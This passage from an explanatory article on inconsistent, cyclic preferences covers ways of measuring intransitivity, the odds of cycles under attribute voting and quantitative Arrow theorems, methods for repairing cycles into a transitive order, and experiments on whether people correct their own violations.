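| 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 teas, 1 coffee | $5 | $4 |

In week 1, Maria buys the basket with extra coffee even though the other basket is cheaper, which suggests that she prefers the one with extra coffee. In week 2, she buys the other basket even though the one with extra coffee is cheaper.

The most common measure of such contradictions is the critical cost-efficiency index, which the economist Sydney Afriat proposed in the 1970s. Suppose we infer that Maria prefers what she bought only to baskets that cost less than a certain fraction of what she spent. The index is the highest fraction at which her choices no longer contradict each other, so a consistent shopper scores 1. Maria's index is 0.8, because 80 per cent of $5 is $4.

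A money pump index instead measures how much a trader could make from Maria. A trader who starts with the week 1 basket can sell it to her for $5 and buy the week 2 basket for $4. A week later, the trader sells her that basket for $5 and buys back the first for $4. The trader now has the original basket and $2 more, which is 20 per cent of what Maria spent. The two measures agree in this case.

Afriat's index and the trader's profit give different results if one of Maria's preferences is much weaker than the other. Suppose that in week 2, tea costs $1.70 and coffee $1.60. Maria still pays $5 for two teas and a coffee, but the other basket would now cost $4.90. Afriat's index rises to 0.98, because ignoring a difference of ten cents removes the contradiction. But the trader can still make $1.10, or 11 per cent of her spending.

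Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions the common reading of Afriat's index as a measure of wasted income and argues that a person with less stable preferences than someone else can score as more rational. *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency* shows that the index is equivalent to a measure of how different two options must be before a person can tell them apart. On this interpretation, a low score may mean that Maria has trouble telling the baskets apart, as the coffee drinker does with neighbouring cups.

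The total money pump, an index that Lanier and colleagues study, has a different drawback as a measure of intransitivity. Suppose Maria buys one coffee when it costs $1 and two when it costs $2, because she has more to spend in the second week. She could have saved $1 by buying two in the cheap week and one in the expensive week, so the index counts this as a money pump. But she may prefer more coffee to less, which is a transitive preference. Lanier and colleagues prove that the index equals the smallest amount of utility she could have wasted, assuming an extra dollar is always worth the same to her. Indices that other economists proposed in 2011 and 2013 avoid this problem because they count only trades that exploit contradictions between choices.

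### How often would voting attributes produce cycles?

If a brain chose between options by letting their attributes vote, the chance that its preferences formed a cycle would depend on how the attributes ranked the options. Suppose there are three options and each attribute is equally likely to rank them in any of the six possible orders, independently of the others. With three attributes, as with three voters, the chance of a cycle is 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. With very many attributes, it is about 8.8 per cent, according to a 1952 calculation by Georges-Théodule Guilbaud described in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020).

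Even 8.8 per cent is far below the 25 per cent for coin tosses, because each attribute's own ranking is transitive. Only one of the three rankings that put A above B also puts B above C. A ranking that agrees with one step of a cycle is therefore likely to disagree with the next.

Cycles are more common when the votes are close. With three attributes, the closest possible vote is two to one. Of the 216 combinations of rankings, 102 produce a two-to-one vote on every pair, and 12 of these, or about 11.8 per cent, produce cycles. The 102 combinations are the ones in which no option is worse than another on every attribute, so someone who has ruled out the obviously inferior options is more likely to face a cycle. With very many attributes, the chance of a cycle approaches 25 per cent when all three votes are nearly tied, because a small shift could tip each vote either way, which makes all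 eight patterns of results about equally likely. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) studies this case, which matters for the experiments on gambles because researchers deliberately chose options that were close in overall value.

Agreement between attributes makes cycles less common. Koehler and Mossel analyse a model in which voters tend to adopt similar rankings. As this tendency grows stronger, the chance of a cycle under majority voting falls from 8.8 per cent towards zero. Beyond a critical point, the chance shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Perfect disagreement between two attributes can also prevent cycles. If price and quality rank the options in exactly opposite orders, their votes cancel out and a third attribute decides every choice.

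In the picture experiment, at most 4.4 per cent of triples were cyclic. Voting by three attributes with independent random rankings would produce 5.6 per cent, even before allowing for slips. The difference is weak evidence against voting, since nobody knows how the attributes ranked the pictures, but it suggests that random rankings are a poor model of ordinary choices.

### Would a different voting rule help?

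Arrow's theorem guarantees only that a rule that meets his other conditions produces a cycle for at least one combination of rankings. With ten attributes and three options, that could be one combination in about 60 million, so a brain might use a rule that almost never produces cycles.

Mathematicians have shown that this is impossible unless the rule is close to a trivial one. Gil Kalai proved the first result of this kind, for three options and rules that are balanced, meaning that each option in a pair wins exactly half the time when the rankings are random. If such a rule produces cycles with a probability below ε, it differs from a dictatorship in at most Kε of all combinations, where K is a constant. (A dictatorship here includes a rule that always reverses one voter's ranking.)

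Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, removed the requirement of balance and allowed any number of options. He proved that for any ε above zero there is a probability δ, independent of the number of voters, such that any rule with a chance of cycles below δ is within ε of a rule that never produces them. With three options, a rule that never produces cycles is either a dictatorship or a rule that ranks a particular option always first or always last and decides between the other two in any way.

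The dieter follows neither kind of rule. She chooses by health when starving is an option, and by taste when both options are foods. If her health and taste rankings of the three options were random, her choices would form a cycle whenever starving was in the middle of the health ranking and the two foods were in opposite orders in the two rankings. The chance of this is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, almost twice the chance for majority voting with very many attributes.

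Several assumptions limit how far these theorems apply to minds. Like Arrow's original theorem, they don't apply to a brain that adds up cardinal values or compares a whole menu at once. They also assume that each attribute's ranking of the options is random and independent of the others. Rankings by quality and price aren't independent in a shop where better goods usually cost more. Mossel extends his theorem to some cases where the rankings aren't all equally likely, but every ranking must still be possible and exactly as likely as its reverse.

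Mossel's guarantee is also extremely weak. His δ is exp(−C/ε²¹), where C is a constant, so when ε is 0.1, the exponent is −C × 10²¹. He expected the true bound to be much better, and *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010) improved it using parts of his proof. For a choice with only a few attributes, Arrow's theorem already gives a useful minimum. With three attributes and three options, any rule that can produce a cycle does so in at least one of the 216 possible combinations, or about 0.5 per cent.

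Someone whose preferences almost never form a cycle could be choosing by a single attribute, as Ranyard and colleagues found for many people with transitive choices between gambles. She could also be adding up values, or the attributes of her options might rarely conflict in the way a cycle requires. We can't tell from the rarity of her cycles which explanation is correct.

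## How can a transitive order be built from cyclic choices?

When a person's choices form a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them. Anyone who wants a transitive order has to overrule some of the choices, treat some options as equal, or leave some options unranked. Researchers have proposed methods of all three types. The participant from the brain-imaging experiment, who chose 20 times between each pair of gambles, makes a good test case again:

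| Preference | Choices | Margin over one half |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 20 of 20 | 0.50 |
| B over C | 16 of 20 | 0.30 |
| C over A | 19 of 20 | 0.45 |

### Treating a cycle as a tie

The simplest method is to count two options as equally good whenever a chain of preferences leads from each to the other. The participant's preferences lead from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, so all three gambles tie. Options outside the cycle keep their places. If the participant preferred all three gambles to a fourth, the fourth would still come last.

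This method never ranks an option above one the person preferred to it, but it discards more information than any other method. The person who ranked five gambles from A down to E, except for preferring E to A, has preferences that run in a circle through all five. The method therefore ties them all, and a single slip erases all ten of her preferences. In her case, the result is no more useful than that of a rule that treats every pair as equal whatever the person chose, which Nishimura mentions only to reject.

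Declaring a tie between just two of the options may not remove the cycle. Katja Grace, who writes about risks from AI, gives an example that the blogger niplav quotes in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*. Someone prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. She notices that she is inconsistent about oranges and pears, and decides to value oranges only as much as pears. But she still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples.

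### Reversing as few preferences as possible

Slater's measure of inconsistency also provides a method of repair: make the fewest reversals that remove every cycle, and keep the order that results. The participant needs only one reversal, but any of the three will do:

- Reversing A over B gives B, C, A.
- Reversing B over C gives C, A, B.
- Reversing C over A gives A, B, C.

No rule can choose between these orders if it uses only the direction of each preference and treats the options alike. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, the cycle stays the same, so a rule that ranked A first would also have to rank B first.

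The strength of each preference can be used to resolve the cycle. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing the order that contradicts the fewest individual judgements. The order C, A, B contradicts 17 of the participant's 60 choices (16 of B over C and one of A over C). The order A, B, C contradicts 23, the order B, C, A contradicts 25, and the other three orders contradict at least 35. Kemeny's method therefore picks C, A, B, which overrules the weakest of the three preferences, B over C.

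Three options have only six possible orders, so it is easy to check them all. But ten options have more than 3.6 million orders, and 20 have about 2.4 quintillion. Finding the fewest reversals is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. It is hard because cycles overlap, so one reversal can break several of them, and the best way to break one cycle depends on all the others. This matters little in experiments like Tversky's, since five gambles have only 120 orders.

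### Editing a graph of preferences

*Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a draft niplav posted with working but very slow code, extends this idea to people who haven't compared every pair. The program draws an arrow for each preference, counts how many arrows it would have to add or delete to produce each possible ranking, and keeps the rankings that need the fewest edits. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, niplav proves that you get the same results by deleting the smallest set of arrows that breaks every cycle and then listing all the rankings that fit the remaining arrows.

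The draft's main example has seven options. The person prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, c to e, e to f, f to g, and g to b. Five of these preferences form a cycle through b, c, e, f and g, and deleting any of them breaks it. Yet the program finds that 49 of the 5,040 possible rankings are equally good repairs.

Most of these ties exist because the person has compared only seven of the 21 pairs. If the program deletes the preference for b over c, for example, 29 rankings fit the remaining arrows, because a only has to be above b, and d only has to be below c. Missing comparisons can cause ties even without a cycle. If Maria prefers a to b and has compared neither with c, c could go first, second or third.

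The average number of tied repairs rose as options were added. According to the later article, the average over all possible graphs is 1.5 for two options, 2.6 for three, 4.9 for four and 9.4 for five. In random samples, it was about 18 for six options and 36 for seven. Before running the program on larger graphs, niplav thought the average was more likely to fall steadily than to rise steadily.

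These averages don't measure how often cycles leave a person with several equally good repairs. In the graphs that niplav counted, about a quarter of pairs have no arrow and another quarter have arrows in both directions, which stand for indifference. Two options can't form a cycle of strict preferences, so every tie with two options comes from a missing arrow or from indifference. The tied repairs also shrink as a share of all rankings, from 75 per cent with two options to less than 1 per cent with seven.

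The method can also change preferences that seemed consistent. Maria might rank fruit consistently and dairy products consistently, but have cycles among foods as a whole. The repair with the fewest edits can then change her ranking of the fruit. But niplav proves that if she prefers everything in one group to everything outside it, every repair with the fewest edits keeps those preferences.

One could instead require that each consistent part of a person's preferences survive in at least one of the repaired rankings. But niplav (2023) found that no method can guarantee this and also meet another criterion, keeping the number of rankings manageable. Suppose Maria has ten separate cycles of three options each, and prefers everything in the first cycle to everything in the second, and so on. Choosing one preference from each cycle gives a consistent set of preferences, and there are 3¹⁰, or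 59,049, ways to choose. A ranking can agree with at most two preferences in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of these sets. Maria would need at least 58 rankings to preserve them all.

### Starting with the strongest preference

Another method, which voting theorists call ranked pairs, goes through the preferences from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. For the participant, it first accepts A over B and then C over A. Together these imply C over B, so it skips B over C. The resulting order is C, A, B, as with Kemeny's method.

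*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) uses a similar procedure for a person who has to accept a new preference, such as one that follows from a moral commitment. Suppose she ranks A over B over C and must now accept C over A. She can't keep both A over B and B over C. Her new order is C, A, B if the first matters more to her, and B, C, A if the second does. If they matter equally, she gives up both, and only C over A remains. This avoids an arbitrary choice between the two orders, but leaves B unranked.

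Accepting preferences in order of strength is much faster than searching through every order, but one strong preference can override several weaker ones that together count for more. Suppose Maria has these preferences among four options:

| Preference | Margin |
|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 |
| A over C | 0.4 |
| D over A | 0.3 |
| B over D | 0.2 |
| C over D | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.1 |

The method accepts the first three preferences, which put D above A, and A above B and C. It then has to skip B over D and C over D, which have a total margin of 0.4, and ends with the order D, A, B, C. Kemeny's method would overrule only D over A, which has a margin of 0.3, and give A, B, C, D, so D would be last instead of first.

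### Fitting scores

Ranking the options by their scores from the Hodge decomposition also gives a transitive order. The participant's scores were 0.05 for C, 0.017 for A and −0.067 for B, so the order is again C, A, B, with A much closer to C than to B.

If a person has compared every pair equally often, each option's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of options. C beats A by 0.45 and loses to B by 0.3, so its score is (0.45 − 0.3) / 3 = 0.05. Ranking by these scores gives the same order as ranking by how often the person chose each option. The participant chose C 23 times, A 21 times and B 16 times. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* points out that this method is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting system in which each voter gives more points to the options they rank higher.

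This method is fast and produces a single set of scores whenever the comparisons connect all the options. But it can reorder preferences that were already transitive. Suppose Maria chooses A over B 11 times out of 20, A over C 12 times, and B over C all 20 times. Her majority choices rank A first, B second and C third. But she has chosen B 29 times and A only 23, so this method gives B the highest score, while Kemeny's method would keep her original order.

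Maria may choose B over C every time because the comparison is easy. If C is slightly worse than B in every respect, she can choose B consistently without valuing it much more highly. This would weaken one defence of the new order, which is that she barely favours A over B, while her choices between B and C suggest that B is very good.

In niplav's tests on random graphs of seven options, fitting scores kept a person's largest consistent sets of preferences intact about 83 per cent of the time on average, compared with 93 per cent for the method that makes the fewest edits. These graphs recorded only the direction of each preference, so the tests are little evidence of how the methods compare when margins are available.

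Economists can also fit a utility function to a shopper's inconsistent purchases. Lanier and colleagues choose the function under which the shopper's purchases wasted the least utility. They prove that this function approaches the shopper's true utility function as the data accumulate, if the mistakes come from misperceiving prices in certain ways, such as relying on outdated ones. The proof assumes that the shopper has a true utility function.

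### Keeping only undisputed preferences

Two methods leave options unranked when the evidence conflicts. In the first, from Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond revealed preference*, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available. Only the participant's preference for A over B passes this test, because the participant never chose B over A but chose C over B four times and A over C once. The method therefore ranks A above B and leaves C unranked.

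If the participant had been consistent in each pair, all three preferences would count as unambiguous, and the cycle would remain. A choice from all three gambles at once would break it. If the participant picked A, C over A would no longer be unambiguous, because C was also available. Picking B or C would eliminate one of the other preferences in the same way. This works for a cycle of any length, because whatever the person picks from the whole cycle, she has turned down an option that she supposedly always chooses over it. Bernheim and Rangel's relation therefore never contains a cycle when it is based on choices from every possible menu.

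The resulting ranking may still not be transitive. If the consistent participant picked A from the full menu, the method would rank A above B and B above C, but leave A and C unranked. This is enough to guide a choice from the menu, since nothing ranks above A.

The second method, Nishimura's transitive core, always gives a transitive result if the person has compared every pair. It ranks x at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

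- If the person finds z at least as good as x, she also finds it at least as good as y.
- If she finds y at least as good as z, she also finds x at least as good as z.

The participant's preference for A over B fails the first condition, because the participant prefers C to A but doesn't find C at least as good as B. The other two preferences fail for the same reason. The core therefore doesn't rank any of the gambles, even as equal, since that would also be a claim about the participant's true preferences.

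The core can do better with other preferences. For the person with a single slip among five gambles, it ranks B above C and C above D, and drops only A and E.

It works best for someone like the coffee drinker. Suppose she can taste a difference of two grains of sugar but not one. The first two cups taste the same to her, but she prefers the first to the third and can't distinguish the second from the third. The core therefore ranks the first cup above the second. Repeating the comparison along the row recovers the full order of the cups, including differences she can't taste directly. Nishimura proves that the core recovers the order for any preferences with a fixed threshold of this type, as long as the options span more than twice the threshold.

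Bernheim and Rangel's method and the transitive core can leave options unranked, but when Bouacida and Martin (2017) tested them in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, both usually narrowed the choice to one or two options for people who had made contradictory choices. The tests used choices that 102 students made between payment plans, and ten years of grocery purchases by 1,190 single-person households. About half of the students and all of the households made contradictory choices. For these people, Bernheim and Rangel's method left an average of 1.3 options unbeaten on each menu in both data sets, while the transitive core left 1.4 for the students and 1.7 for the households.

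The core gave clearer results when more of a person's contradictions were direct, as when someone chooses x over y one week and y over x the next, rather than longer cycles like the participant's. The core had no cycles for any household, while Bernheim and Rangel's relation contained a cycle for 21 per cent of households, which is possible because the grocery data didn't include choices from every menu.

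### Using choices from larger menus

In 2015, the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed a method that also uses choices from larger menus, but ranks every option. As Bouacida and Martin describe it, the method counts, for each possible order, how many higher-ranked options the person must have ignored to make each choice. It then selects the order with the lowest total. Apesteguia and Ballester call the total the swaps index.

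When a person chooses between only two options, she can ignore at most one better option, so the method gives the same result as Kemeny's. The participant's order is C, A, B, with 17 swaps. If the participant had also chosen from all three gambles five times and picked B each time, she would have ignored two better gambles each time under the order C, A, B. This would add ten swaps, for a total of 27. The total for A, B, C would be 28, and the total for B, C, A would stay at 25. B, C, A would then have the fewest swaps, so the five new choices would move B from last place to first.

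### Cycles among continuous options

Some preferences concern amounts that vary continuously, such as wealth and security. In a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, based on Justin Shovelain's ideas, Michael Aird represents these preferences as a vector field. On a graph with wealth on one axis and security on the other, an arrow at each point shows which change a person would like most from there, and the arrow's length can show how much she would like it.

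If her preferences come from a utility function, the arrows showing which small changes she prefers point uphill on a landscape whose height is utility. But the arrows might instead run in a circle, so that she prefers each small step and ends up where she started. No landscape could produce such arrows, because a path that always goes uphill cannot return to its starting height. Helmholtz decomposition separates the arrows into a part that fits a landscape and a part that circulates. This is a continuous version of fitting scores, and keeping only the landscape part gives a transitive order. Aird was confident about the core ideas but considered claims about their practical use more speculative.

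In the draft on editing graphs, niplav suggested using the same picture for lotteries. With three possible prizes, every lottery is a point in a triangle, and each corner is a lottery that guarantees one prize. If a person maximizes expected utility, all the arrows in the triangle have the same direction and length, because moving one percentage point of probability from a worse prize to a better one always adds the same amount of expected utility. The draft proposes turning and stretching the person's actual arrows as little as possible until they all match, but gives no procedure for this.

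Removing cycles is not enough to make preferences over lotteries fit expected utility. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Both options in the first decision include an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. The second decision replaces that $1 million with nothing in both options and is otherwise the same, so the change shouldn't matter to someone who maximizes expected utility. The two preferences involve four different lotteries, so there is no cycle to remove.

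*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* found no satisfactory way to repair inconsistent preferences over lotteries. Arrows between prizes can't represent them, and a list of preferences between all possible lotteries would be infinite. In *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018) take a more cautious approach, similar to the transitive core. They keep the largest part of a person's preferences that is transitive, ignores what two lotteries have in common, and is coherent with her original preferences.

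### What a new option can change

The methods differ in whether they always give one answer, whether they rank every pair, and how they react to a new option. The table assumes that the person has compared every pair:

| Method | Result for the participant | One answer? | Ranks every pair? | Can a new option reverse a ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying the cycle | A, B and C equal | Yes | Yes, with ties | No, but it can create a tie |
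| Fewest reversals | Three possible orders | Often not | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny's method | C, A, B | Unless totals tie | Yes | Yes |
| Strongest first | C, A, B | Unless strengths tie | Yes | Yes |
| Fitted scores | C, A, B | Yes | Yes, with ties | Yes |
| Unambiguous choice | A over B only | Yes | No | No, but it can remove one |
| Transitive core | Nothing ranked | Yes | No | No, but it can remove one |
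| Swaps index | C, A, B | Unless totals tie | Yes | Yes |

Four of the methods rank the gambles in the order C, A, B. If the participant had seen only B and C, all four would have ranked B first, because the participant chose B over C 16 times out of 20. Adding A puts C ahead of B, even though the choices between B and C are the same.

Any method that always gives a strict ranking and follows the person's preference between two options has this problem. Given the participant's gambles two at a time, it must rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. No strict ranking of all three gambles can preserve all of these, so adding the third gamble must reverse at least one. A method that follows the two-option preferences can avoid this only by allowing ties or gaps.

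The timing of a repair can therefore affect the result. A participant who adopts the order C, A, B will choose C over B if gamble A is later withdrawn. Someone with the same original preferences who waited until A was withdrawn would have no cycle to repair and would choose B. For fitted scores, niplav proves that someone who repairs her preferences after every change in her understanding of the options can end up with different preferences from someone who repairs them once at the end.

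## Which transitive order would be the person's own?

Four of the repair methods produced the order C, A, B for the participant from the brain-imaging experiment. Their agreement doesn't make it the participant's own order, because all four work from the same 60 choices and try to stay close to them. To claim that it is, someone would have to explain why the participant made those choices, find out what the participant thinks of them, or both.

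### Correcting the cause

If we know what distorts a person's choices, we can try to work out what she would have chosen without the distortion. The result depends on what we take the distortion to be.

The prize falls by $25 and the chance of winning rises by 3 percentage points from A to B, and again from B to C. Suppose the participant gives a $25 difference a weight of 2 and a $50 difference a weight of 4, but gives a 3-point difference in the chance of winning a weight of 1 and a 6-point difference a weight of 5. The participant then prefers A to B and B to C, each by 2 to 1, but prefers C to A by 5 to 4.

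One economist might say that the participant gave the small differences in probability too little weight. If 6 percentage points are worth more than $50, then 3 should be worth more than $25, so the corrected order is C, B, A. Another might say that the participant gave the large difference too much weight. If 3 percentage points are worth less than $25, then 6 should be worth less than $50, so the corrected order is A, B, C. A third might say that the participant has a fixed ranking and makes mistakes equally often on every pair. The most likely ranking is then the one that contradicts the fewest choices.

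| Suspected cause of the cycle | Corrected order | Choices contradicted, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences in probability counted too little | C, B, A | 37 |
| Large differences in probability counted too much | A, B, C | 23 |
| Slips | C, A, B | 17 |

The slips explanation stays closest to the choices but is the least plausible. It implies that the participant preferred C to B but chose B 16 times out of 20. Even someone tossing a coin would choose B at least that often less than 1 per cent of the time.

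More choices between these gambles could not settle the dispute between the first two economists, because they agree about how the participant chooses and so predict the same choices. They disagree only about which of those choices are mistakes.

Other evidence can sometimes help. The average winnings are $145 for A, $152 for B and $157.50 for C, so if the participant wants to win as much as possible on average, the first economist is right. But a person can reasonably care about the size of the prize for its own sake, and then the averages don't determine what they prefer.

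Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. They take their name for this approach, "preference purification", from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, although they acknowledge in a reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), that he does not fully endorse it. They argue that the approach assumes a rational agent with coherent preferences inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that causes the errors. In their view, nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent, and supporters of the approach just assume that it is rational.

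In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and could then sell it back valued it at $7.12, even though both groups were choosing whether to go home with a mug or money. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In another experiment, workers ordered a free snack for the following week, and more of them chose unhealthy snacks if they ordered in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Again, we can't tell from the inconsistency whether their true preference is for the healthy or the unhealthy snack.

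Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks an expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, we can safely assume that she wanted to pay less, so we can compare her choice with an objective ranking by price. There is usually no such ranking when someone's preferences among lunches or job contracts form a cycle. Even if Maria paid full attention to the dean's three contracts and knew everything about them, she might still care more about rank in two comparisons and more about salary in the third.

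*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification without the inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. On this view, purified preferences need not already exist somewhere in her mind. This answers the psychological objection but makes the choice between orders more pressing, because C, B, A and A, B, C are both coherent, and coherence alone gives no reason to choose one over the other.

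### Showing people their own cycles

Savage once reversed one of his preferences after thinking it over, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". If other people do the same when they see that their preferences form a cycle, they can make those preferences transitive themselves.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. The participants first decided whether to let certain rules determine some of their choices. Under the transitivity rule, a participant who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. A participant who didn't want the rule would choose between A and C herself. These decisions could affect how much money participants received. To check that people weren't agreeing to every rule, the researchers also offered the opposite of each one, such as a rule that would give the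 participant C over A.

Of the participants, 83 per cent selected transitivity as a rule and 11 per cent selected its opposite. Everyone then made 33 choices between lotteries, and 43 per cent of those who had selected transitivity violated it at least once. The researchers then showed each participant her violations next to the rule. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

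| Response | Violations of transitivity (41) | Violations of its opposite (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule | 5% | 50% |
| Left both as they were | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or remained inconsistent after a change | 12% | 27% |

This is good evidence that many people want to be transitive, and that they don't simply obey any rule they have selected. But many of the violations may have been slips. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) points out that in two of the three sets of lotteries testing transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others on average and less risky. Someone who chose inconsistently there was probably inattentive, and would naturally correct the mistake when she saw it. We can learn little from such corrections about people who repeat the same cycle week after week.

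Bayle and colleagues also reanalysed the data for each of the six rules separately. Participants corrected their choices significantly more often for the rule than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second rule requires that someone who picks A from A, B and C also pick A over B. They repeated the experiment for this second rule with 451 people online. On average, participants who had selected the rule and violated it corrected 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. The effect appeared again, but the correction rate for the rule was well below the 71 per cent found in the original laboratory experiment. Nobody has yet repeated the test for transitivity in this way.

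Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They dropped the opposite rules, which might have made the ordinary ones look better by comparison, and called the rules "choice assistants". They also used lotteries that give people a reason to choose in a circle, such as these three:

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance | Average |
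|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 | €12.60 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 | €10.70 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 | €9.00 |

Someone might choose Y over X because she would hate to get €5 when she could have had €14. She might choose Z over Y to avoid getting €3 when she could have had €9, and X over Z because she would hate to miss the €24.

In the main experiment, 68 per cent of the 237 participants in Bonn selected transitivity, and 28 per cent violated it. At the end, everyone could revise all their choices, including the consistent ones. The researchers called a violation a mistake if the participant ended up accepting and following the rule, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the rule and still violating it. Roughly three quarters of the transitivity violations that fell into one of these groups were intentional.

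That figure depends heavily on how one classifies people who changed nothing. A participant who never selected the rule, violated it and then changed nothing counts as having violated it intentionally, though she may have been tired or may have declined the rule only because she preferred to choose for herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected the rule, so they left out anyone who rejected transitivity from the start. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had initially selected the rule, the intentional share fell to a little under half.

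Even participants who correct their choices may not be revealing an order they already had. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants reported being troubled most by the inconsistent choices and switching all of them to what the rule would pick. This person may have used the rule to settle difficult decisions, as one might use a coin. In an online version of the experiment, which tested a different rule, people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while people with above-average scores did each about equally often. Changing one's choices to fit a rule is therefore not a reliable sign of careful thought.

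The way the experimenter presents a cycle could also affect how people repair it. Suppose Maria reads on the screen that because she chose A over B and B over C, the rule would have chosen A over C. Her choice of C over A then looks like the mistake. If the explanation had started from B over C and C over A, her choice of A over B would have looked like the mistake instead. To find out whether a revised order is stable, researchers would need to show people the same cycle from different starting points and ask again some weeks later, which neither experiment did.

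### Preferences about preferences

A person can also have preferences about what she prefers. The dieter prefers celery to starving, starving to a sundae, and the sundae to celery. Reversing any one of these preferences would make them transitive, so the method of fewest reversals doesn't determine which to reverse. But if she wishes she didn't prefer the sundae to celery, her wish is a reason to reverse that preference and keep the other two, which gives the order celery, starving, sundae.

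Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, gave such preferences a central role in his research agenda for combining a person's many partial and conflicting preferences into a single utility function. The person's views about which of her preferences should count help determine how much weight each one gets. A commenter on *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* argued similarly that the choice of graph edits should depend on the person's own views as well as the number of edits. Another suggestion in the comments was to count some edits more than others. If reversing a preference normally counts as 1, for example, but reversing one that the dieter disowns counts as only 0.5, her three repairs are no longer tied.

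This works only if her preferences about preferences are themselves transitive. Suppose the dieter has three ideals. Health is a reason to give up preferring the sundae to celery, enjoyment is a reason to give up preferring starving to the sundae, and thrift is a reason to give up preferring celery to starving, since starving costs nothing. If she would rather live by health than enjoyment, by enjoyment than thrift, and by thrift than health, she has a second cycle, and each ideal would remove a different preference from the first. She could appeal to still more general preferences, but those may be no more consistent.

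A general preference can also conflict with particular ones. Someone who selects the transitivity rule has expressed a preference about her preferences, but she can't use it to decide which of them to change. She might look at each of the three choices in her cycle, approve of them all, and still want her preferences to be transitive.

A person's preferences about her preferences are not always a better guide to what she wants. If the dieter learned as a child to be ashamed of enjoying food, she might, on reflection, give up her wish not to want the sundae rather than her desire for it. Her opinion of her preferences is evidence about which order is hers, but it needs the same scrutiny as the preferences themselves.

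### Does an incoherent person have a reason to become coherent?

Katja Grace questions the assumption made so far that the person has some reason to want a transitive order. Losing $60 to the dean is bad by one of Maria's standards, but the swaps that cost her the $60 are good by another. Grace asks why Maria should reform her preferences because of the first standard and ignore the second.

Grace generalizes the problem with an example about apples. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. She can then treat $1 and $2 as equally good, since each is as good as an apple. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to her, it is worth both one apple and two apples. Her inconsistency spreads to everything she can trade for apples or money, much as any conclusion follows from a contradiction in logic. She can therefore justify becoming less coherent as easily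 as becoming more coherent.

One reply is that this argument relies on transitivity. The person is indifferent between $1 and an apple, and between an apple and $2. That makes her indifferent between $1 and $2 only if her indifference is transitive, and it isn't. If someone offers her $1 or $2 directly, she takes the $2. Similarly, Maria can compare having contract A with having the same contract and $60 less, and she prefers the first, so she has a preference of her own that counts against what happened in the dean's office. Grace herself observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything.

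This reply gives Maria a reason to avoid being pumped, but not necessarily to become transitive. She could refuse to trade with the dean, or adopt different cyclic preferences that he can't exploit. She would also need to explain why her direct comparison of the start and the end should count for more than the steps in between. The natural explanation is that she has to live with the contract and money she ends up with, while the swaps are over in a minute. That is a good reason for someone who cares about results, as nearly everyone does, but it is not a requirement of logic.

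Another reply is that people who become coherent tend to stay that way. A person with cyclic preferences always prefers some other option to the one she has chosen, so she may keep revising. Someone with a transitive order has no such conflict. This might help explain Grace's impression that people become more coherent over time. But even if the reply correctly predicts which orders people will settle on, it doesn't show that they should settle on them, since someone who ranked everything alphabetically would be just as free of conflict.

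The most persuasive reply is that many people want to be coherent. Most participants in both experiments selected the transitivity rule before they saw their own violations. A person who wants to be coherent has more reason to remove a cycle than to add one. But her reason comes from her own attitudes, so the reply doesn't show that someone who has considered the matter and doesn't want to be coherent is making a mistake.

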